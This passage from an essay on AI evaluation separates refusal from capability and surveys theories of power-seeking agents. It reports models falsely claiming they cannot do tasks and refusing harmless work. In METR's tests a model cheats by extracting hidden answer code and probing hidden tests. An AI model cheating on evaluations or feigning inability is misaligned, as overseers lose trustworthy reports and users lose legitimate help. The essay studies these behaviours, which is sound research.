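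GPT-4o's mistaken refusals resemble Flash-Lite's false claims, because in both cases the model could have answered. GPT-4o's mistakes are more understandable, though, because the questions it wrongly refused had slight flaws, while the question about the anemometer had none.

Models that answered more accurately were not reliably better at refusing. In the Qwen family, answer accuracy rose from 13.0 to 56.1 per cent between the models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but refusal accuracy stayed below 17 per cent at every size. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 extra tokens for reasoning improved its refusals by less than one percentage point, so more reasoning tokens would not have solved the problem. The type of training mattered more. In the OLMo family, models trained on comparisons between better and worse replies refused more accurately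 than versions trained only to imitate good ones.

Some of the test items may be faulty. A human expert checked 180 altered questions from each set and approved 93.1 per cent of those with a single document and 88.3 per cent of those with several. Claude 4 Sonnet, which did best on the single-document questions, also helped to judge the results for that set. But neither problem is large enough to explain why every model refused correctly less than half the time with several documents. A more important limit is that Muhamed and colleagues tested whether models refuse when the information is defective, not when a request violates a policy. A model that notices contradictory revenue figures may still be bad at telling a dangerous request from a harmless one.

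### The evidence for "learned incapacity"

False claims of inability might also come from training a model to avoid certain subjects. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the replies that people prefer. In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) suggests that such training could lead a model to withhold answers on sensitive subjects and claim that it lacks the function or information to give them. Lee calls this *learned incapacity*, after *learned helplessness*, the psychological finding that animals and people may stop trying to escape something unpleasant after repeatedly being unable to control it.

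The evidence is a single conversation in which the model replied 86 times. The model, which Lee does not name, analysed in detail whether a recruitment start-up could succeed in South Korea, including regulation, competitors and possible business models. But when Lee asked about the company that provided the model, it repeatedly replied that it could not judge without internal documents. When Lee pointed out that it readily analysed other companies, the model agreed that this was an "obvious inconsistency".

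This pattern is suggestive, but the two tasks were not well matched. Public information may be enough to assess a start-up's prospects, while judging whether a company secretly trains its model to sell more expensive products may require internal documents. The model's reply that it lacked them could therefore have been true. Its later agreement with Lee doesn't settle whether it was, because a model may agree with a persistent user whether or not the user is right.

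Lee also chose this conversation because it showed the pattern, and pressed the model to explain its contradictions. Lee classified the replies and has kept the full transcripts confidential, so nobody else can check the classification or repeat the conversation with the same model. Lee acknowledges that the study does not establish what caused the refusals or whether other models behave the same way.

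Lee also offers a formula for the model's tendency to refuse:

> tendency to refuse = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − C)))

Here *A* is the pressure to comply with policy, *C* is the model's competence at the task, and *β* is a positive number that sets how sharply the tendency changes. Lee presents *A* and *C* as ways of describing a conversation, not as quantities inside the model. The formula makes refusal less likely as competence rises, but this need not hold, since a highly competent model could refuse every question on a subject.

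A worse problem is that Lee measures the severity of learned incapacity by the absolute difference between *A* and *C*, which ignores which of them is larger. A model with a competence of 10 and no pressure to refuse would therefore have the same severity as a model with no competence under a pressure of 10. Yet if *β* is 1, the first model would almost never refuse.

A better test would give a model the same public company report many times, changing only the company's name so that it is sometimes the model's provider and sometimes a competitor. If the model analysed the competitor but claimed to be unable to analyse its provider, a lack of information could not explain the difference. Paturi and colleagues used this kind of matched comparison, so their evidence that models falsely claim inability is much stronger than Lee's. Learned incapacity remains a plausible hypothesis about one cause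 of these claims.

### One model with different safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a clearer example of refusal changing while the underlying model stays the same. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, the numbers set during training. Fable is available to the public, with extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer restrictions in those fields and is available only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted.

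For cybersecurity, software monitors the model's internal activity and flags suspicious conversations. A separate language model then helps determine whether to block them. When a safeguard blocks Fable, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over on most interfaces. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the earlier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

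The safeguards intervened consistently in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, Mythos, which uses the same underlying model as Fable, produced a fully working attack in 245 of 250 trials based on known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Fable's scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what the public could do with Fable, but not to what the model could do without the safeguards.

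The safeguards don't block tasks for being difficult, either. Fable may look for security flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which computers run. Anthropic makes this distinction because attackers are more likely to lack the source code. It admits that the safeguards still block some harmless work.

The difference was smaller on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific tasks, where Mythos scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 55.8 per cent. Their weights are identical, so the safeguards may explain the gap. Chance could also account for part of it, since each score had a standard error of up to 2 percentage points.

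The weaker model's answers can also affect the scores. In at least one health test, Anthropic let the weaker model, Claude Opus 5, answer whenever a safeguard blocked Fable. A good answer from Opus 5 gave the user what she wanted, but it was not evidence of what Fable's own model could do.

Instructions can change how often a model declines even without these extra safeguards. Anthropic tested the model without general instructions and then with the ones it uses on its consumer website. The instructions raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 94.67 to 99.53 per cent, and the share of harmless requests it refused from 0 to 0.34 per cent. A refusal rate therefore depends on the instructions and safeguards as well as the model, so a tester who reports only the model's name gives an incomplete account of the result.

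### Successes that break the rules

A tester also needs to decide how to treat a passing score that an agent got by doing something forbidden. In a mild case, Epoch AI did not count a mathematical disproof by GPT-6 Astra that was sound but went over the spending limit. In other cases, the agent passes the test without doing the task at all.

METR (2026) found this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same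 basic software.

The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failure, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest of three horizon estimates puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both, but METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. It judged from other test results and the general trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

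Discarding the attempts in which an agent cheats can give a misleading success rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at long tasks. It succeeds on 30 by permitted means, fails on 20 and cheats on 50. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success and 60 per cent if we discard the cheating. The 60 per cent is accurate only if the agent would have done equally well by permitted means on the 50 attempts where it cheated. If it cheats mainly when it can't find a proper solution, 60 per cent is too high.

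Counting cheating as failure has the opposite problem. If the agent could have solved some of those tasks properly but found a shortcut first, 30 per cent understates what it could do. Counting cheating as failure still makes sense for a user who needs a working program, because an agent that has only fooled the test has not produced one. If cheating counts as success, a high score may reflect an ability to find flaws in tests rather than to solve the tasks.

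Testers could fix the flaw the agent exploited and run the task again to find out what it could do by permitted means. They could also state the rules more clearly, since METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If the agent then solved the task properly, its earlier cheating would not have been a sign of inability. If it failed, testers would still need to check whether it had tried to solve the task or spent its time looking for another shortcut.

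## One measure of power or several

One agent clearly has more power than another to do something if it is at least as likely to succeed, at no greater cost and with no more difficulty, and does better in at least one of these respects. Decision theorists call this relation *dominance*. We can apply it without deciding how much cost is worth bearing for a better chance of success, or how many pounds an hour of effort is worth. Cohen's reply to Goldman relies only on comparisons of this kind. A poor man hands over ten pounds as easily as a rich man but loses more by it, and the two senators both enjoy their work but one has much more of it to do.

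Dominance gives no answer when each of two agents does better in a different respect.

### Three appeals

Suppose the council has refused three equally wealthy householders permission to build a fence. Each can appeal, but must pay whether or not the appeal succeeds. A has a lawyer who charges £50 and wins 90 per cent of appeals. B has a friend who charges £5 and wins 50 per cent. C has a lawyer who charges £60 and wins 40 per cent.

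A and B both dominate C, because each has a better chance for less money. Neither dominates the other. One way to rank all three is to calculate what an appeal would gain them on average:

> expected net gain = *p* × *v* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *v* is what permission is worth to the householder, and *c* is the cost of the appeal.

| Householder | Chance of success | Cost | Net gain if permission is worth £200 | Net gain if permission is worth £50 |
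|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90% | £50 | £130 | −£5 |
| B | 50% | £5 | £95 | £20 |
| C | 40% | £60 | £20 | −£40 |

C ranks last in both columns, and would for any positive value of *v*. A ranks above B if permission is worth £200 and below B if it is worth £50, and the two tie at £112.50.

Neither A's nor B's lawyers, fees or chances change between the two cases, so it would be odd to conclude that A has more power than B in the first and less in the second. The net gain measures how much an appeal is worth to a householder, which is a good reason to appeal, but it rises if she merely comes to care more about fences. Goldman's inverse rule doesn't help either, because it leaves out the chance of losing and so gives B ten times as much power as A.

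The comparison also depends on whether the householders can try again. If B can appeal as often as he likes, and each appeal has an independent chance of one half, then four appeals give him a chance of about 94 per cent for at most £20. He can make ten appeals for the price of A's one. B then has the better chance at every level of spending that would pay for A's lawyer, so his power schedule is higher than hers. But if his appeals all fail for the same reason, such as a councillor who opposes all fences, making more of them doesn't improve his chance.

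If we keep the dimensions separate, each one we add can break an existing ranking. B dominates C in the table. But suppose B's friend expects him to spend a weekend collecting signatures from the neighbours, while C's lawyer does everything. B's appeal is then cheaper and more likely to succeed, but more difficult. Adding another dimension could never restore the ranking, because B's appeal would still be harder and C's would still cost more. Anyone who compares many agents in many respects should therefore expect to leave a lot of them unranked, and it is natural to look for a formal measure that combines the dimensions neutrally.

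### An average over goals

The best-known attempt to measure power in AI research is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measures it by averaging.

Their agent moves between states by taking actions, some of which may have uncertain results. A reward function *R* gives each state a number, which represents how good it is for the agent to be there. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The optimal value V\*(*s*) is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent in state *s* can expect if it acts in the best possible way for *R*. To see how much an agent could achieve without knowing its goal, Turner and colleagues average this over reward functions drawn from some distribution *D*:

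> average optimal value of *s* = the average of V\*(*s*) over the reward functions in *D*

They find two problems with using this as a measure of power. It includes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can no longer do anything about, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. They therefore subtract the first reward and rescale the result:

> POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)] over *D*

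Suppose *D* gives every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its present state gets an average reward of 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either will take the better one, whose reward is 2/3 on average, so its POWER is 2/3. A third agent can stay where it is or go back and forth to a second state, but can't remain there. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), which is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1, so the measure sensibly ranks it between the other two.

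This measure can include cost, because a reward function can give low numbers to the states an agent passes through on its way to something good, and these reduce the total. But if we draw every state's reward from the same distribution, being beaten is as likely to be rewarded as penalized. We can fix this by choosing a distribution in which nearly every reward function gives a low number to being beaten, though that requires deciding what counts as a cost before calculating power.

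The definition of POWER mostly leaves out difficulty. Because it assumes the best possible behaviour, an agent that would take years to find the right plan has the same POWER as one that would see it at once. Turner and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results about which agents tend to seek power to many agents that do not act optimally. Allowing for imperfect plans would still leave out some difficulty. A removal man who uses most of his strength to get every box downstairs has the same POWER as a colleague who does it easily, unless his tiredness changes where he can go next or the reward he gets.

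The choice of *D* also matters a great deal. If the only reward function in *D* rewards being in the state the agent can never leave, that state has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues give this example, but their main comparisons do not depend on any one distribution. They show that when one position contains a copy of all the options in another, plus some more, it has at least as much POWER for most distributions. This result is much closer to dominance than to an average, and it is the most convincing part of the theory as an account of who has more power.

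### The chance of success if one tries

Braham proposes a narrower measure, that of a *specific freedom*, which is the freedom to do one particular thing. He distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. Power is the ability to force an outcome, freedom is being unprevented from doing or having something, and success is getting what one wants. Someone who has the power to do a thing is therefore free to do it, but someone without that power may also be free to do it because other people have chosen not to stop her.

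In his main example, *a* can perform some action only if at least two of three other people, *b*, *c* and *d*, consent. Braham calls the people who say yes a *coalition*, and a coalition is winning if it is large enough for the action to go ahead. His measure of *a*'s freedom is:

> freedom of *a* = the chance that *a* performs the action, given that *a* chooses to
>
> = the probability of a winning coalition that includes *a* / the probability of any coalition that includes *a*

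If each of the other three is equally likely to say yes or no, there are eight equally likely combinations of answers, and four of them contain at least two consents, so *a*'s freedom is 1/2. It would be 1/8 if *a* needed all three to agree, and 1/2 again if *a* needed only one particular person's permission. Braham accepts that a dictator can leave someone as free as a majority vote does, because his measure concerns whether other people prevent an action, not how they decide.

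He uses coalitions because sometimes several people together prevent an action that no single person prevents. If *b*, *c* and *d* all refuse, none of them could let *a* go ahead by changing only their own answer.

Braham also has a reason for counting only cases in which *a* tries. Suppose other people drag a man to Downing Street and make him hold up a placard. Nobody has prevented him from holding it, but it would be unnatural to count this towards his freedom of expression. To avoid a gap in the definition when people don't try, Braham assumes that they always do.

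This makes the measure unsuitable for comparing people's power in Cohen's sense, though that was never its purpose. Braham deliberately leaves out natural obstacles, such as a crevasse that traps a mountaineer, and psychological ones, such as phobias. A woman who can't bring herself to pick up a spider is still completely free to do so if nobody would stop her. A neighbour who charges £500 for consent counts the same as one who gives it for nothing, provided that both would say yes. Having more of the resources an action requires can never make an agent less free to perform it. But resources count only by affecting the chance of success, so having more makes no difference to someone who would succeed anyway.

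When comparing AI systems, it is useful to separate whether an agent tries from what happens when it does. A measure of success alone would not distinguish an agent that tried and failed from one that never tried.

### Why a complete ranking fails

Ranking agents by either measure requires assumptions that someone could reasonably reject. Tarsney (2025) proves in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that, for one important purpose, no measure can avoid such assumptions.

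The paper examines whether we can predict that an AI agent will choose the more powerful of two positions when we don't know what it wants. A position gives an agent a set of *lotteries*, each of which is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The simplest way to compare positions is by inclusion, a form of dominance in which one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set, because it can ignore any extra lottery it doesn't want and may benefit from one it does. Cost is counted as part of the outcome, so "my friend catches his plane and I still have ten pounds" is a different outcome from "my friend catches his plane and I have nothing". Difficulty is counted only if the outcomes also record how much effort the agent made.

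Inclusion leaves most pairs of positions unranked, since nearly every real choice closes off something. Tarsney therefore tries looser relations, such as one that compares how wide a range of lotteries each position offers, regardless of which outcomes they contain. He then asks whether any relation could rank every pair. Such a relation would be useful for prediction only if an agent with random goals were always at least as likely to choose a higher-ranked position as a lower-ranked one. "Random" here means that no outcome is favored in advance, that no set of goals is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

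The proof needs only two positions. With four possible outcomes, an agent in the *remove* position can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the *boost* position, the agent can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the other three with 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please might give a value of 1 to three of the outcomes and 0 to the fourth. It will choose *remove*, which lets it rule out the bad outcome and so gives it an expected value of 1. With *boost*, the bad outcome always has a probability of at least 1/6, so the agent's expected value is at most 5/6.

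An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a value of 1 and the rest a value of 0. It can expect a value of 1/3 with *remove* and 1/2 with *boost*, so it will choose *boost*.

A complete ranking has to place *remove* at least as high as *boost*, or *boost* at least as high as *remove*. The first kind of ranking fails when the agent is very likely to be hard to please, and the second fails when the agent is very likely to be easy to please. The definition of "random" allows both cases. It forbids ruling out any set of goals, but a distribution can make one kind of agent as close to certain as we like and still leave every other set of goals a small chance. So no complete ranking gives the guarantee.

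Averaging does not avoid the problem. Tarsney considers a measure that takes every possible event, finds the highest probability the agent could give it, and averages the results. An event here is any set of outcomes, such as "the first or the third". For the two positions, the highest probabilities are:

| Size of event | Number of such events | *Remove* | *Boost* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One outcome | 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
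| Two outcomes | 6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Three outcomes | 4 | 1 | 5/6 |
| All four outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Boost* is better by 1/6 for the four smallest events, and *remove* is better by 1/6 for the four events with three outcomes. These differences cancel out, so the two positions have the same average power. Yet few agents of either extreme kind would be indifferent between them. The average doesn't show that the positions are good for different things, just as the net gain from an appeal doesn't show whether the lawyer was reliable or cheap.

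We can rank all positions by their average, but the result shows that such a ranking can't reliably predict choices unless we know more about what agents want. If we learned that most agents were hard to please, we would have a good reason to rank *boost* above *remove*. Even without knowing what agents want, we can rank *absolute power* at the top, because an agent that has it can bring about any outcome for certain, and no agent that maximises expected value would prefer another position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But weaker agents among many others have to give up some options to gain others, so a ranking that reliably predicts choices will often leave some of their positions unranked relative to each other.

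Tarsney also discusses a warning by the philosopher Gallow that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, it becomes trivially true that more power is useful. This is a reason not to build cost into the definition of power too early. We could no longer ask whether a power was worth what it cost to use, because anything too costly would not count as a power.

### Attempts and successes

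A benchmark score for an AI agent is also a combined measure, usually the share of all tasks that the agent completes. At a stated budget, we can divide it into two parts:

> overall success rate = attempt rate × success rate among attempts

The attempt rate is the share of tasks that the system does not decline and that no safeguard blocks. The success rate among attempts is close to Braham's measure of freedom, since both concern what happens if an agent tries, but the success rate also reflects the system's own limitations. The equation is only arithmetic, and it holds if every success comes from an attempt by the system under test. If a weaker model answers whenever a safeguard blocks the system, its answers have to be counted separately.

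Suppose two models each take a test of 100 tasks. Model R refuses often, attempting 30 tasks and completing 27. Model F fails often, attempting 90 tasks and also completing 27.

| | Model R | Model F |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempt rate | 30% | 90% |
| Success rate among attempts | 90% | 30% |
| Overall success rate | 27% | 27% |
| Overall, if a larger budget halves the failures among attempts | 28.5% | 58.5% |
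| Overall, if the model attempts everything and succeeds as often as before | 90% | 30% |

Models R and F have the same overall score, but a developer should improve them in different ways. More time or money can raise Model R's score by at most three percentage points if it keeps refusing the same tasks, but changing its refusal policy might raise the score much further. For Model F, a larger budget could raise the score a great deal, while fewer refusals could add at most ten points. The difference also matters to somebody worried about misuse, because Model R could become much more useful to an attacker who found a way around its refusals.

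This is the basic case for separate scores. Neither part measures only power. A high attempt rate might reflect recklessness, and a low one might reflect good judgement, an excessively strict safeguard or a false belief that the model can't do the task. But someone who knows both parts can at least start to investigate which explanation is right.

### Measuring what systems tend to do

Some researchers want to measure AI systems' *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, as well as their capabilities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests often fail to separate propensities from capability or refusal policies when the situations tested vary in difficulty. They also think the usual mathematics is wrong for propensities.

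The standard model of capability comes from research on human testing:

> P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the system's capability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, *a* is a positive number that sets how sharply the chance of success changes, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The chance of success rises with capability. Propensities are different because a system can have too much of one as well as too little. Suppose a model has to choose between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A model that is too risk-averse will choose the $10, and one that is too risk-seeking will choose the chance of $500.

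Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and multiply two curves together:

> P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

In this equation, θ is the strength of the propensity, and *A* scales the curve so that it reaches 1 halfway between the limits. If there is no upper limit, the equation becomes the one for capability, so capability is the special case in which an agent can never have too much.

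To say that one agent dominates another, we have to know which direction is better on each dimension. More success, lower cost and less difficulty all count in an agent's favour. A higher attempt rate does so only if the agent ought to attempt those tasks. So we can say that one agent dominates another in capability at a given budget, but we can't automatically count fewer refusals as another advantage.

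To test the approach, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave twelve models instructions that pushed them towards one extreme or the other. They measured four propensities, including risk aversion and *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to give opinions about things one doesn't know. They chose easy questions so that wrong answers would reflect a propensity rather than a lack of capability. In most cases, the measured propensity closely followed the instructions.

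The next test was whether propensities helped to predict success on 360 other questions, half of which could not be answered from the text supplied. For each model, a program used ratings of how much each question demanded in 18 kinds of capability, with or without similar ratings for propensities, to predict which questions the model would get right. When the models had neutral instructions, adding all four propensities raised the program's average accuracy from 0.673 to 0.693, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The improvement was small, even though the test was chosen because the tendency to answer without knowing should matter there.

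Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since extended the method to 28 propensities, from risk aversion to conformity, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. They describe capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do, and cite the European Union's AI Code of Practice among the sources that recommend considering propensities. One of the 28 is a "need for power", a tendency to seek impact or control, which does not measure how much of either a system has. The list does not include a general tendency to refuse, so the battery would not replace an attempt rate. It also would not cover a safeguard outside the model, which can block a task whatever the model tends to do.

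The battery also needs more work before anyone relies on it. One language model wrote the questions and gave each an intended range of propensity for which a certain answer would be right. Another model rated the questions without seeing those ranges. Its range matched the intended one exactly in only 30.5 per cent of cases, though both ends were within one level in 83.2 per cent. The seven-level scale allows 28 ranges, so exact matches were far more common than they would be by chance. But an error of one level in seven is large for a measure meant to distinguish between similar systems. Romero and colleagues point out that this comparison only checks the questions and does not estimate any system's propensities.

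### Four objections to separate scores

One worry about the simpler division into attempts and successes is that the attempted tasks may be easier than the refused ones. Model R may complete 90 per cent of its attempts because it refuses everything hard. If it attempted the 70 tasks it refused and completed only 7 of them, its score would be 34 per cent instead of the 90 per cent in the table. A critic can fairly say that publishing the 90 per cent would mislead people more than publishing the 27 per cent, which at least describes what users will get.

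A defender of separate scores can concede this and report a range. Model R's success rate on the whole test would be 27 per cent if it would fail every task it refused, and 97 per cent if it would complete them all. Model F's range is only 27 to 37 per cent. So we know much less about Model R's capability than about Model F's, which their identical overall scores don't show. Testers can narrow the range by running a version of the model without its safeguards, or by comparing the two models on tasks that both attempted. But if a model refuses every task of a certain kind and no unrestricted version is available, testers should report its capability on those tasks as unknown.

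Another objection is that refusing well is itself a capability, so it makes no sense to separate refusal from capability. Muhamed and colleagues describe refusing questions with flawed source material as an ability that developers can train. The formula also gives a model too low a score when a test includes questions it ought to refuse. On the 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the text, a perfect model would answer 180 correctly and decline the other 180. Its attempt rate would be 50 per cent and its success rate among attempts 100 per cent, so its overall score would be only 50 per cent, even though it made no mistakes.

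This is a good objection to using the formula on such tests, but a weak one to reporting the rates separately. Muhamed and colleagues found that models that answer accurately are not always good at refusing, so one number can't measure both. A report should give the attempt and success rates on tasks the model ought to do, and the refusal rate on tasks it ought to decline. Deciding which tasks belong in which group remains difficult. If a document contradicts itself, the tester can decide from the text whether a model should refuse. But people disagree about when a model should refuse requests that might be dangerous, so the tester has to say whose policy the test applies.

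The third objection is that *budgets affect whether a system attempts a task*. A model with ten dollars might decline a long task that it would start with a hundred. Suppose the larger budget raises its attempt rate from 30 to 60 per cent and lowers its success rate among attempts from 90 to 80 per cent. Its overall score then rises from 27 to 48 per cent. The success rate among attempts probably fell because the model took on harder tasks, but that rate alone would make it look as if more money had made the model worse.

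We can't say precisely how much of the 21-point gain comes from making more attempts, because the answer depends on which rate we change first. Changing the attempt rate first adds 27 points, and the lower success rate then takes away 6. Changing the success rate first takes away 3 points, and the extra attempts then add 24. The critic is right that the two parts are not independent properties of a model, but that doesn't make one score better, because the overall rate also changes with the budget. A tester can report both parts at each budget and compare success on the tasks the model attempted at both budgets. If the model completes more of those tasks with a hundred dollars, the extra money has increased what it can do.

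Finally, *users need one answer*. A person choosing between two agents has to pick one, and separate scores don't settle which. People may also weigh the scores badly or look only at the largest number. Anyone can understand a single figure, and for many users the overall success rate at a budget they can afford is a sensible choice.

Even a user who wants a single answer may need the separate scores to work it out. Suppose that each completed task is worth £10 to her, that each attempt costs £2 whether or not it succeeds, and that refusals cost nothing. On 100 tasks, Model R earns her £270 and costs £60, a net gain of £210. Model F earns the same £270 but costs £180, leaving £90. Model R is clearly better for her, but the combined score doesn't show this because it is 27 per cent for both models. A user who loses a customer whenever an agent refuses a task might prefer Model F. Each user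 can work out a single answer from the separate scores, but no single published score could give both of them the right one.

How much the parts matter may depend on how familiar the tasks are. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues repeated their prediction test on six existing benchmarks, including law school admission questions and a civil service examination. When the program had already trained on questions from the same benchmarks, adding propensities improved its accuracy by 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When it had to predict results on a benchmark it had not trained on, the improvement was 0.019, and ten of the twelve models showed a gain. This fits the idea that the overall score is often enough for someone whose work closely resembles the test, but that someone with new kinds of task has more reason to look at the parts. It is not a direct comparison of one score with several,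 because the program already had the 18 capability ratings in both cases.
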